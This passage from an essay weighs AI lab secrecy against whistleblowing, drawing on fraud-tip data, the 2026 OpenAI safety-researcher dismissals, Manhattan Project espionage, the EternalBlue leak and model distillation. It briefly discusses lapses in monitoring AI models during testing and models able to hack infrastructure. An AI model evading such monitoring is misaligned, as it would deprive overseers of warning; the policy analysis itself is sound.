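Money seems to have encouraged employees to come forward. Under US law, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

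The SEC also pays for tips, at 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In fiscal year 2025 it paid more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A refused tip may have been true but old, or the SEC's investigators may not have used it. The year before, the SEC paid over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), so an employee thinking of coming forward cannot count on a particular sum.

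The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Any office that invites warnings about AI should expect something similar, and will need enough staff to find the serious ones.

### What whistleblowers pay for speaking

Dyck and colleagues found that the employee stayed unnamed in 45% of the cases that employees exposed. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their duties. Many told reporters that they wouldn't speak up again.

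Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They picked the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so most are well known. The employer or others retaliated in 57 to 67% of cases, and speaking out harmed the person's career in 43 to 57%. These figures are ranges because the sources were unclear about some cases. Four of the 30 people received death threats.

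At least 87% of them had spoken up partly or wholly for moral reasons, while money played a role for 27%. Half went first to someone inside the organisation. By their last attempt, more than 80% had gone to an outsider, which suggests that many went public only after a quieter approach had failed.

At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But a year is a long delay relative to the wrongdoing itself, which lasted a median of about three years in the 19 continuing cases with a known end date.

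These retaliation figures come from unrepresentative samples. Both studies leave out employees who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, and Beri and Baker also leave out those whose warnings achieved nothing. Reporters may prefer a whistleblower who has suffered, which would make retaliation look more common than it is. But some employees probably stayed silent because they expected worse treatment than those who spoke. A worker who mentions a problem to a supervisor very likely faces less danger than either study suggests, but we can't calculate how much less from these samples.

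### How much of this carries over to AI

The ACFE figures cover cases where someone was stealing from an employer, which the employer generally wants to know about. A lab may be about to profit from a dangerous new capability, so an employee who objects is asking it to give something up. The frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are a better guide in that respect because the company itself was the suspect, and employees exposed a smaller share of those frauds.

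Fraud is also illegal everywhere, whereas training a model that can hack into power stations may be legal. An accountant who finds forged invoices knows that somebody has done wrong. A lab researcher who sees a frightening test result has to decide whether building such a model is wrong, whether colleagues have already dealt with the danger, and whether it is serious enough to risk a career over. Sensible people on the same team could disagree about these questions.

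At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. In a compartmentalised lab, employees who see only part of a danger may not know enough to raise a convincing alarm.

Confidentiality is a further obstacle. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article on algorithms and civil rights, describes how trade secrecy hinders people who want to expose what software does. Katyal describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk a lawsuit for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

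In some ways, insiders can notice and report dangerous capabilities more easily than fraud. In the ACFE cases, only 11% of fraudsters made no attempt to hide what they did. Labs test their own models for dangerous capabilities, so dozens of people may see the results within days. AI researchers can also find another job quickly, which makes dismissal less of a threat, though this doesn't help someone whose shares in the company are still tied up or who objects to working for any lab.

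Speed is the biggest problem. A tip that arrives after a year can still help stop a fraud, and the authorities may recover some of the money. But if companies announce AI models only a few months after developing them, a warning that took as long as a typical fraud tip would come after the announcement.

### The Right to Warn letter and the labs' own channels

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), two legal researchers, the agreements indefinitely barred signers from criticising OpenAI, even over facts that were already public, and employees who refused to sign stood to lose company shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

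A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

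OpenAI also fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who within months published the best-known argument that labs leak too much.

The labs have since written whistleblowing policies, which critics consider weak. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's policy gave few specific guarantees. Most of the company's staff could lose their jobs at any time, along with some very large future payments. Complaints also went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if one became a dispute.

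In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, campaigners who distrust internal channels still expect employees to raise most risks inside the company first. They want labs to publish their policies so that staff can compare them. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied raised their concerns internally first.

It is not yet clear how lab employees see these channels. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has been running an anonymous survey that asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they might raise, what would stop them and which channels they know about. It plans to publish a report. People with a grievance may be more likely than others to respond, and because the survey is anonymous, AIWI can only check indirectly that respondents work at the labs, for example by including questions that only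 a real employee would find easy.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), members of Congress have cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

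Nobody leaked this warning before the attack, which helps explain why the press gave the public no advance notice. At least two employees had seen the weakness and reported it to the people with the most power to fix it. Those executives seem to have cared more about the schedule. Secrecy was not the obstacle, since they could have checked the claim themselves. In late October OpenAI reported that in a replay of the events, its new monitoring tools raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. A replay is an easier test than a live attack because the company knew what it was looking for, but the result suggests that the two employees were asking for something useful.

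### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's outside review, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

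OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not list the violations or link them to METR or Hugging Face.

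Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports more specifically that OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Model designs are method information, so if the suspicion was correct, OpenAI had a reason to act other than silencing critics.

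The researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they believe all their outside contacts fell within the scope of their jobs. In a letter on 8 October, they also denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Each said they were given a different reason. Korbak said he was told, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been negotiating a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI objected that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting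 and had asked IT to remove it, but IT had failed to do so. According to Koch, she said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can talk to an evaluator in good faith, as part of the job, and still break a rule about what to send or how to send it. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people who work on security also use them out of habit, and the deleted texts might have settled the question. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers can hardly prove that they never shared something.

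Their public statements before the dismissals don't settle it either. Balesni posted on 10 September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does but very happy that he could say so. OpenAI can fairly point out that it let them criticise it in public, though the researchers can reply that this lasted only three weeks before they were dismissed.

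Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up. The letter described colleagues as afraid to speak, and Wang told them that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid outsiders altogether, whereas a clear rule against sharing model designs would let them keep discussing safety with outsiders.

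Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss people for sharing safety information. The *Axios* report later that month suggests that the dismissals had not silenced everyone.

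### When an alarm deserves belief

Anyone who hears an insider's alarm has to judge how likely it is to be true, which depends on how reliable the insider is and how common real dangers are.

Suppose there are 10,000 occasions on which a lab might have a dangerous capability, and the danger is real in 2% of them, or 200. Insiders raise the alarm in 60% of the real cases and in 5% of the other 9,800, perhaps because they misread a test or believed a rumour. A regulator then hears 120 true alarms and 490 false ones, so about 20% are right. These insiders are fairly good judges, since they are twelve times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real, but most of their alarms are false because harmless cases are much more common.

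This is Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence. If r is the share of cases in which the danger is real, s the rate of alarms in real cases and f the rate in unreal ones, then:

Chance that an alarm is right = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Now suppose insiders have to bring documents, and this cuts false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of the cases where the danger isn't real. There are still 120 true alarms but only 49 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is right rises to about 71%. The next table shows the results under a few other assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

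| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders give only their word | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| Insiders bring documents | 120 | 49 | 71% |
| Hype raises false alarms to 20% of unreal cases | 120 | 1,960 | 6% |
| Only documents count, and fewer insiders can get them | 40 | 49 | 45% |
| Two insiders raise the alarm independently | 72 | 25 | 75% |

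Hype makes real warnings harder to recognize by adding false alarms. If people constantly hear that some lab has built a world-changing machine, an honest engineer with a real warning sounds like everyone else, even though the engineer is as reliable as before. A company could produce the same effect deliberately by arranging false leaks.

Listeners also start from different beliefs. Someone who thinks the danger is real in 10% of cases rather than 2% should give the first alarm a 57% chance of being right. A safety researcher and a sceptical official can therefore hear the same engineer, both reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to worry.

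A 20% chance that an alarm is real may be enough to justify an inexpensive response such as an inspection. If the regulator looked into all 610 undocumented alarms, it would carry out about five inspections for every real danger it found, which is worthwhile if each danger could kill people. Ordering a lab to stop training a model costs much more, and a regulator would want better evidence first. But even inexpensive checks add up when there are as many tips as the SEC's 27,000.

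### Proof that gives away too much

The fourth row of the table shows the downside of requiring documents. If the requirement cuts the share of real dangers that lead to an alarm from 60% to 20%, because many insiders cannot obtain proof or are afraid to take it, then 160 of the 200 real dangers go unreported instead of 80. The remaining alarms are more believable, though, because documents support them.

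Documents can also spread the danger. If someone leaked a page of test scores from Ostrey, the invented lab whose model could break into water-treatment plants, rivals would learn little, but the page would be easy to fake. A complete log of one attack would be much harder to fake, and an expert could check it, but it would also show which flaw the model used, what tools it had and perhaps how it reasoned. Attackers could copy the attack, and competitors could train their own models on the reasoning.

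Some warnings are about a lab's technical methods. The article in *The Information* that the three researchers deny leaking covered a secret technique behind Astra and the security concerns it raised. An insider may have to explain something about how a model works to show why it is hard to monitor. The insider and OpenAI could then reasonably disagree about whether this was a safety warning or a leak of the company's designs.

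A second witness avoids much of this problem. In the last row of the table, two insiders who reach the same conclusion independently are slightly more convincing than one with documents, and they don't have to hand anything over. But two people who heard the same rumour count as only one witness, and if few people know the secret, there may be no second witness. Requiring two also means that 128 of the 200 real dangers go unreported.

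An insider can also tell an investigator where to look. In fiscal 2025 the SEC agreed in principle to reward a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, named the key witnesses and documents, and helped its staff prepare subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. An Ostrey engineer could similarly tell a regulator to ask for the results of the water-plant test of 3 April. That tip would be useless to a competitor, but it would help a regulator only if the regulator could make Ostrey hand over the results and had someone able to understand them.

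## What leaks and spies give to rivals

To prove that a danger exists, an insider may have to reveal something a rival can use. That is a good reason to seal a lab, unless people can give a warning without helping anyone copy the technology. Rival states, criminals and competing companies have previously obtained both secrets that reveal a danger and secrets that help with copying, and historians and courts have examined what some of them did next.

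### What Fuchs and Hall told Moscow

Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that applies historians' findings to AI, estimates that less than 0.1% of the project's workers were spies. The spies may have achieved so much partly because many held senior jobs.

The two most important spies were physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, came with the British team. Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the laboratory's youngest scientist. Neither knew the other was spying, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

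Both spies described the type of plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a runaway chain reaction starts. A simpler bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but it needs a lot of purified uranium, and the Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of good ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough to make plutonium, but plutonium doesn't work in the simpler bomb. The spies therefore helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage the West had deliberately created. The essay suggests that leaked AI methods could weaken controls on advanced chips in the same way, as Aschenbrenner also feared.

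Having two independent sources helped the Soviet project, because its leaders worried that the FBI had planted false designs and had reason to expect execution if their first test failed. Independent confirmation reassures rivals who want to copy a design as much as it reassures regulators.

In the 1990s Hall said he had originally meant to tell the Soviet Union only that the American project existed, which would have been capability information. But according to Soviet records of his 1944 offer, he also wanted the Soviet Union to "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction", and he went on to supply details of the design.

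After the war, General Groves told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people. They kept the bomb out of the newspapers but missed the Soviet spies Fuchs and Hall. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it focuses on catching employees who talk to reporters, because spies have good reason to avoid the press.

### How much time the spies saved

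The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviets could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies, so by his estimate the spies saved them two or three years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* estimates that Fuchs alone saved them six months to two years.

Georgy Flyorov, the physicist who had noticed the silence in the journals, told an interviewer that spying had saved "maybe one or two years at most" (Salon, *The spy who changed everything*, 2017). He said that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves. Flyorov had worked on the bomb, so he had a reason to play down the spies' part. Former intelligence officers, who claimed the credit in the 1990s, had a reason to exaggerate it. According to History Today, their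 claim made the scientists so angry that they published the secret record, though they admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails.

Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, though he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and that even a small saving may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

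None of these estimates comes from a calculation that anyone could repeat. But Holloway points out that Soviet scientists could use the secrets because they were already so advanced. In other fields too, information about methods is worth most to a rival who is close behind and has the people and equipment to use it.

### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the US government published an account of how it had built the bomb, written by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that two groups with opposite aims had wanted the account published. Some people thought citizens needed the facts to make decisions about atomic weapons. Security officials thought that too many people knew for complete silence to last, and that an official account would limit what anyone else could say.

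Smyth first wrote a fuller version, then decided with the officials what to cut. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* that they kept the basic nuclear physics but removed the work on setting off the bomb, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves wanted to leave out work that an ordinary scientist could not do without special materials, though Smyth admitted he was "not entirely clear" how to apply this rule. The Hanford plutonium works had used a fifth of the project's resources but got only two paragraphs. Groves also asked Smyth to name more people, because scientists who felt overlooked might give away secrets while claiming credit.

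The published version still helped the Soviet Union. According to Gordin, it revealed how large the effort had been and hinted at which approaches worked, while its omissions suggested which did not. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers, and spies filled in some of the gaps.

Groves assumed that the most technical details were the most dangerous. His critics thought that the general outline saved a rival more time, because anyone who knew the right approach would discover the details while pursuing it. Gordin thinks the critics were mostly right. An AI company that wanted to explain why a new model was dangerous might face the same choice about what to reveal. Naming the research direction that worked might help a competitor more than a page of test scores would.

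Undoing a disclosure also proved difficult. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The editors deleted that sentence from the September edition. The Russian translators worked mainly from the September edition, but their version includes the sentence word for word, so somebody had evidently compared the two editions. They may have inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

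Smyth never regretted the report. He thought publication and spying had helped other countries much less than knowing the basic science and being certain that a bomb could work. He also credited the report with informing the debate that put atomic energy under civilian control in the United States. He was defending his own work, but the report shows that a government can publish enough for a serious public debate and still withhold the details of a bomb.

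### The measurement that Fermi kept quiet

The best historical argument for secrecy concerns a single number from early reactor research. Most early reactor designs needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main options were graphite, a form of carbon that was cheap and plentiful, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist who had been campaigning for secrecy since fission was discovered, asked Fermi not to publish. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that Fermi lost his temper but kept the result quiet when their senior colleague George Pegram asked him to.

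In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had, and concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. In the usual account, given in *Piles of piles* (2020), Germany then gave up on graphite and came to depend on heavy water from Norway, which Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly cut off. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that Fermi's silence kept the Germans from correcting Bothe's error and that this doomed their project. Weart was more cautious, writing that publishing Fermi's result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

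*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) has since rechecked the physics. It measures absorption in millibarns, where a lower number means fewer neutrons are lost. Pure carbon absorbs about 3.2, but Bothe calculated 7.5, more than twice the correct value. A German colleague had estimated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. The graphite Bothe tested did absorb about 7.7, because it contained boron, which soaks up neutrons. The best American graphite of 1942 absorbed about 4.1.

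The Germans also found out about the boron. Wilhelm Hanle, at the University of Göttingen, measured it within a few months, and an army review in February 1942 took it into account. The reviewers concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Good graphite required very pure petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and imports from America had stopped in January 1940. The German steel industry was also very short of coke. The Americans had trouble too, until they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and the government gave their orders top priority.

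If Fermi's secret figure had leaked, it would have contradicted Bothe's and might have persuaded the Germans to look harder for pure carbon while they still had time. But if Park and colleagues are right about the shortages, the Germans probably still could not have built a working graphite reactor.

A better example may be a paper that Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, withheld at Szilard's request in May 1940. Turner had worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also split. Weart thinks the paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans. But two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process in June, because they had not seen the connection with fission.

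In both cases the scientists withheld information about methods, and hardly anyone missed a warning as a result. Governments had already heard in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible.

### Stolen hacking tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is much more secretive than any AI company. According to the *Washington Post*, it used a tool called EternalBlue for more than five years, exploiting a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It did not tell Microsoft about the flaw, which Microsoft would have repaired.

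In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The agency then reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, locked people's files and demanded money. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and caused English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which the White House later blamed for more than $10 billion of damage.

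The effect of this leak is unusually clear. The security company Symantec found that earlier versions of WannaCry, without EternalBlue, had infected few computers. Much like stolen model weights, the stolen tool was ready to use, so the attackers did not have to find the flaw or understand how the NSA had found it. They launched the attack only 28 days after the leak. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, but many defenders had not installed it.

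The NSA therefore gave the public no warning while it controlled the tool, and still armed two hostile states when it lost control. Symantec reported in 2019 that Chinese hackers had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the hackers had probably reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack. An organisation that uses a secret capability on a rival may teach the rival how it works.

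### Thefts from AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company is by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the material described the data centres in which Google trains and runs large AI models, including its own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He also founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

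In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the evidence "merely suggested" Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government, with no sign that he meant to give it the secrets. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft in October.

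The theft does not seem to have enabled anything. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers cited the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product and appeared unable to get his company started. He had valuable information about methods but no data centre to use it in and, unlike the Soviet physicists who received Fuchs's papers, no large team.

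Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and nobody has publicly connected the stolen details to a rival's product. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The public learned of the theft only because insiders leaked it to the *New York Times*, which reported it in July 2024.

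Weights have leaked too. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and gave the weights to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody posted them for anyone to download. A programmer soon had a small version running on a laptop, and hobbyists began to modify the models in ways Meta could not control. Meta had already published a paper explaining how it trained the models, but few people could afford to repeat the training, which for the largest model had kept 2,048 specialised chips busy for about three weeks. People who downloaded the leaked weights did not have to pay for that training.

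LLaMA was well behind the best models of its day, and no catastrophe followed its leak. Meta itself released the weights of LLaMA's successor to the public that July. A similar leak of a model that could break into water-treatment plants would be far worse, because nobody could recall the copies.

More recent cases have mostly involved employees or unauthorized access rather than leaks of whole models. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, through one of Anthropic's contractors. This gave them a very capable hacking tool for a time, though they reportedly did not hack anything with it. They did not have the weights. The OpenAI engineer charged in October over a hidden recorder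 has not been tried, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that a rival used the recordings.

A company can also hire people who know the secrets. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on a Google paper about Gemini models and offered them senior jobs. Such hiring is usually legal, and it can transfer skills that documents leave out, such as a sense of which experiments are worth trying. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, this kind of judgement would be particularly hard for spies to steal.

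Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the crucial breakthroughs to China by June 2026. There is no public case of a Chinese company building a leading model from stolen methods, but successful spies leave little evidence. American and British investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949, and they never charged Hall, because a trial would have revealed that they could read Soviet messages. The public learned about him in 1995. The prediction is therefore unproven, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can confidently say it was wrong.

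### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, its training methods or anything else from inside the company. In a process called distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples and trained a small LLaMA model, Alpaca, on them for under $600 in all. In a small blind comparison, Alpaca did about as well as OpenAI's model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that such copies had mainly picked up the original's style and remained much weaker at tasks their training examples did not cover.

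Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works better when those outputs include written reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written reasoning from its own R1 model. One of the smaller models solved 73% of the problems on a hard mathematics test, compared with 80% for R1. OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, partly to protect its competitive position. A whistleblower who released long records of a model's reasoning could therefore give competitors useful training material.

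Some companies appear to do this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which might pass for ordinary use. The White House has also accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of any Chinese model's ability came from these exchanges, since the companies also do original research.

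A rival can distill a model using only the access that the company sells, so stopping employees from talking doesn't prevent distillation. The company can prevent it by keeping the model unreleased, as long as nobody gets access to it without permission.

### Knowing that something can be done

A rival can benefit from learning that something is possible, even without learning how to do it. Smyth concluded that Hiroshima itself was "the great disclosure" the United States made in 1945. It showed every industrial country with good scientists that a bomb would work, and it was then only a matter of time before they could build one. Stalin began a crash programme within weeks of the bombing.

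An earlier disclosure both alerted Hitler's opponents and helped to start his uranium programme. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published an estimate of how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, although Szilard had begged them to wait. The figure suggested that a chain reaction was possible. According to Weart, a British physicist then decided to warn his government, German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and the news may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

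The more possibilities such news rules out, the more it helps a rival. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ideas, exactly one of which works, and each takes a month to test. On average, the lab will find the right one after 5.5 months. If it hears only that a competitor has succeeded, the search takes just as long, but the lab is more likely to fund it. If it also learns that the answer is one of three particular ideas, the average falls to two months.

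No rival released anything comparable to OpenAI's o1 in the ten months after the leak about its forerunner, Q*. OpenAI then announced o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released an early reasoning model 69 days later, on 20 November, and reported that it beat the available version of o1 on a difficult mathematics test. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the full o1 in mathematics, and published its weights and an account of its methods.

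The contrast suggests that a vague rumour helps rivals much less than a working product. But it doesn't measure the value of merely knowing that something is possible, because OpenAI had disclosed more than o1's existence. The company confirmed that it trained o1 by trial and error, published graphs showing that more training and more thinking time improved its results, and gave several examples of its reasoning. Rivals could use those facts to rule out many other ideas. DeepSeek also had a head start, since it had described the main training technique behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI has also said that DeepSeek copied its models' outputs. DeepSeek denies doing so deliberately for R1, but acknowledges that web pages in its training data may have contained some.

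Rivals will often learn less from news that a model can do something dangerous than they learned from o1. Several labs already test their models for hacking skills, so they would not be surprised to hear that a competitor's model could break into water-treatment plants. They would learn more from hearing that a lab had achieved something most researchers thought impossible or not worth the money. A lab that warns people about such a result will give something away, but it can describe what the model does without revealing which research direction produced it.

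### What each kind of information is worth

The water-plant example involved five kinds of information. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above. They apply where the people receiving a warning can act on it and the copier is a competing lab or a criminal group.

| Information | Value for warning | Value for copying | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Moderate | Usually low, sometimes high | Officials know what to ask about. Rivals gain most if they had thought it impossible, as with the atomic bomb. |
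| How strong it is | High | Low to moderate | Test scores help defenders decide how urgently to act. Rivals get a target to aim at, and full logs could also teach them an attack or serve as training data. |
| An incident has happened | High | Low, if the report omits unrepaired flaws | Victims can check their systems, and harm is harder to dismiss than a prediction. Technical details could let criminals repeat the attack. |
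| How the lab built the model | Low | High for a close competitor, low for most criminals | Specialists may see which other labs will soon have the capability. Soviet physicists could use stolen designs, while Ding apparently could not use Google's. |
| The model weights | Low, if defenders can use the model under supervision | Very high | A thief can use the capability at once, as hackers did with EternalBlue, and nobody can recall the copies. The file alone does not explain how to build the next model. |

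## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

News of a lab's progress can change how rivals behave even if it contains nothing they can copy. A rival that learns it is slightly behind may skip safety tests to catch up, while one that finds itself hopelessly behind may stop trying. Kokotajlo came to support openness partly because he thought rivals were already moving almost as fast as they could. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when each reaction is likely.

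### A race in which care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- **µ** measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking risks.
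- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works properly, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own.

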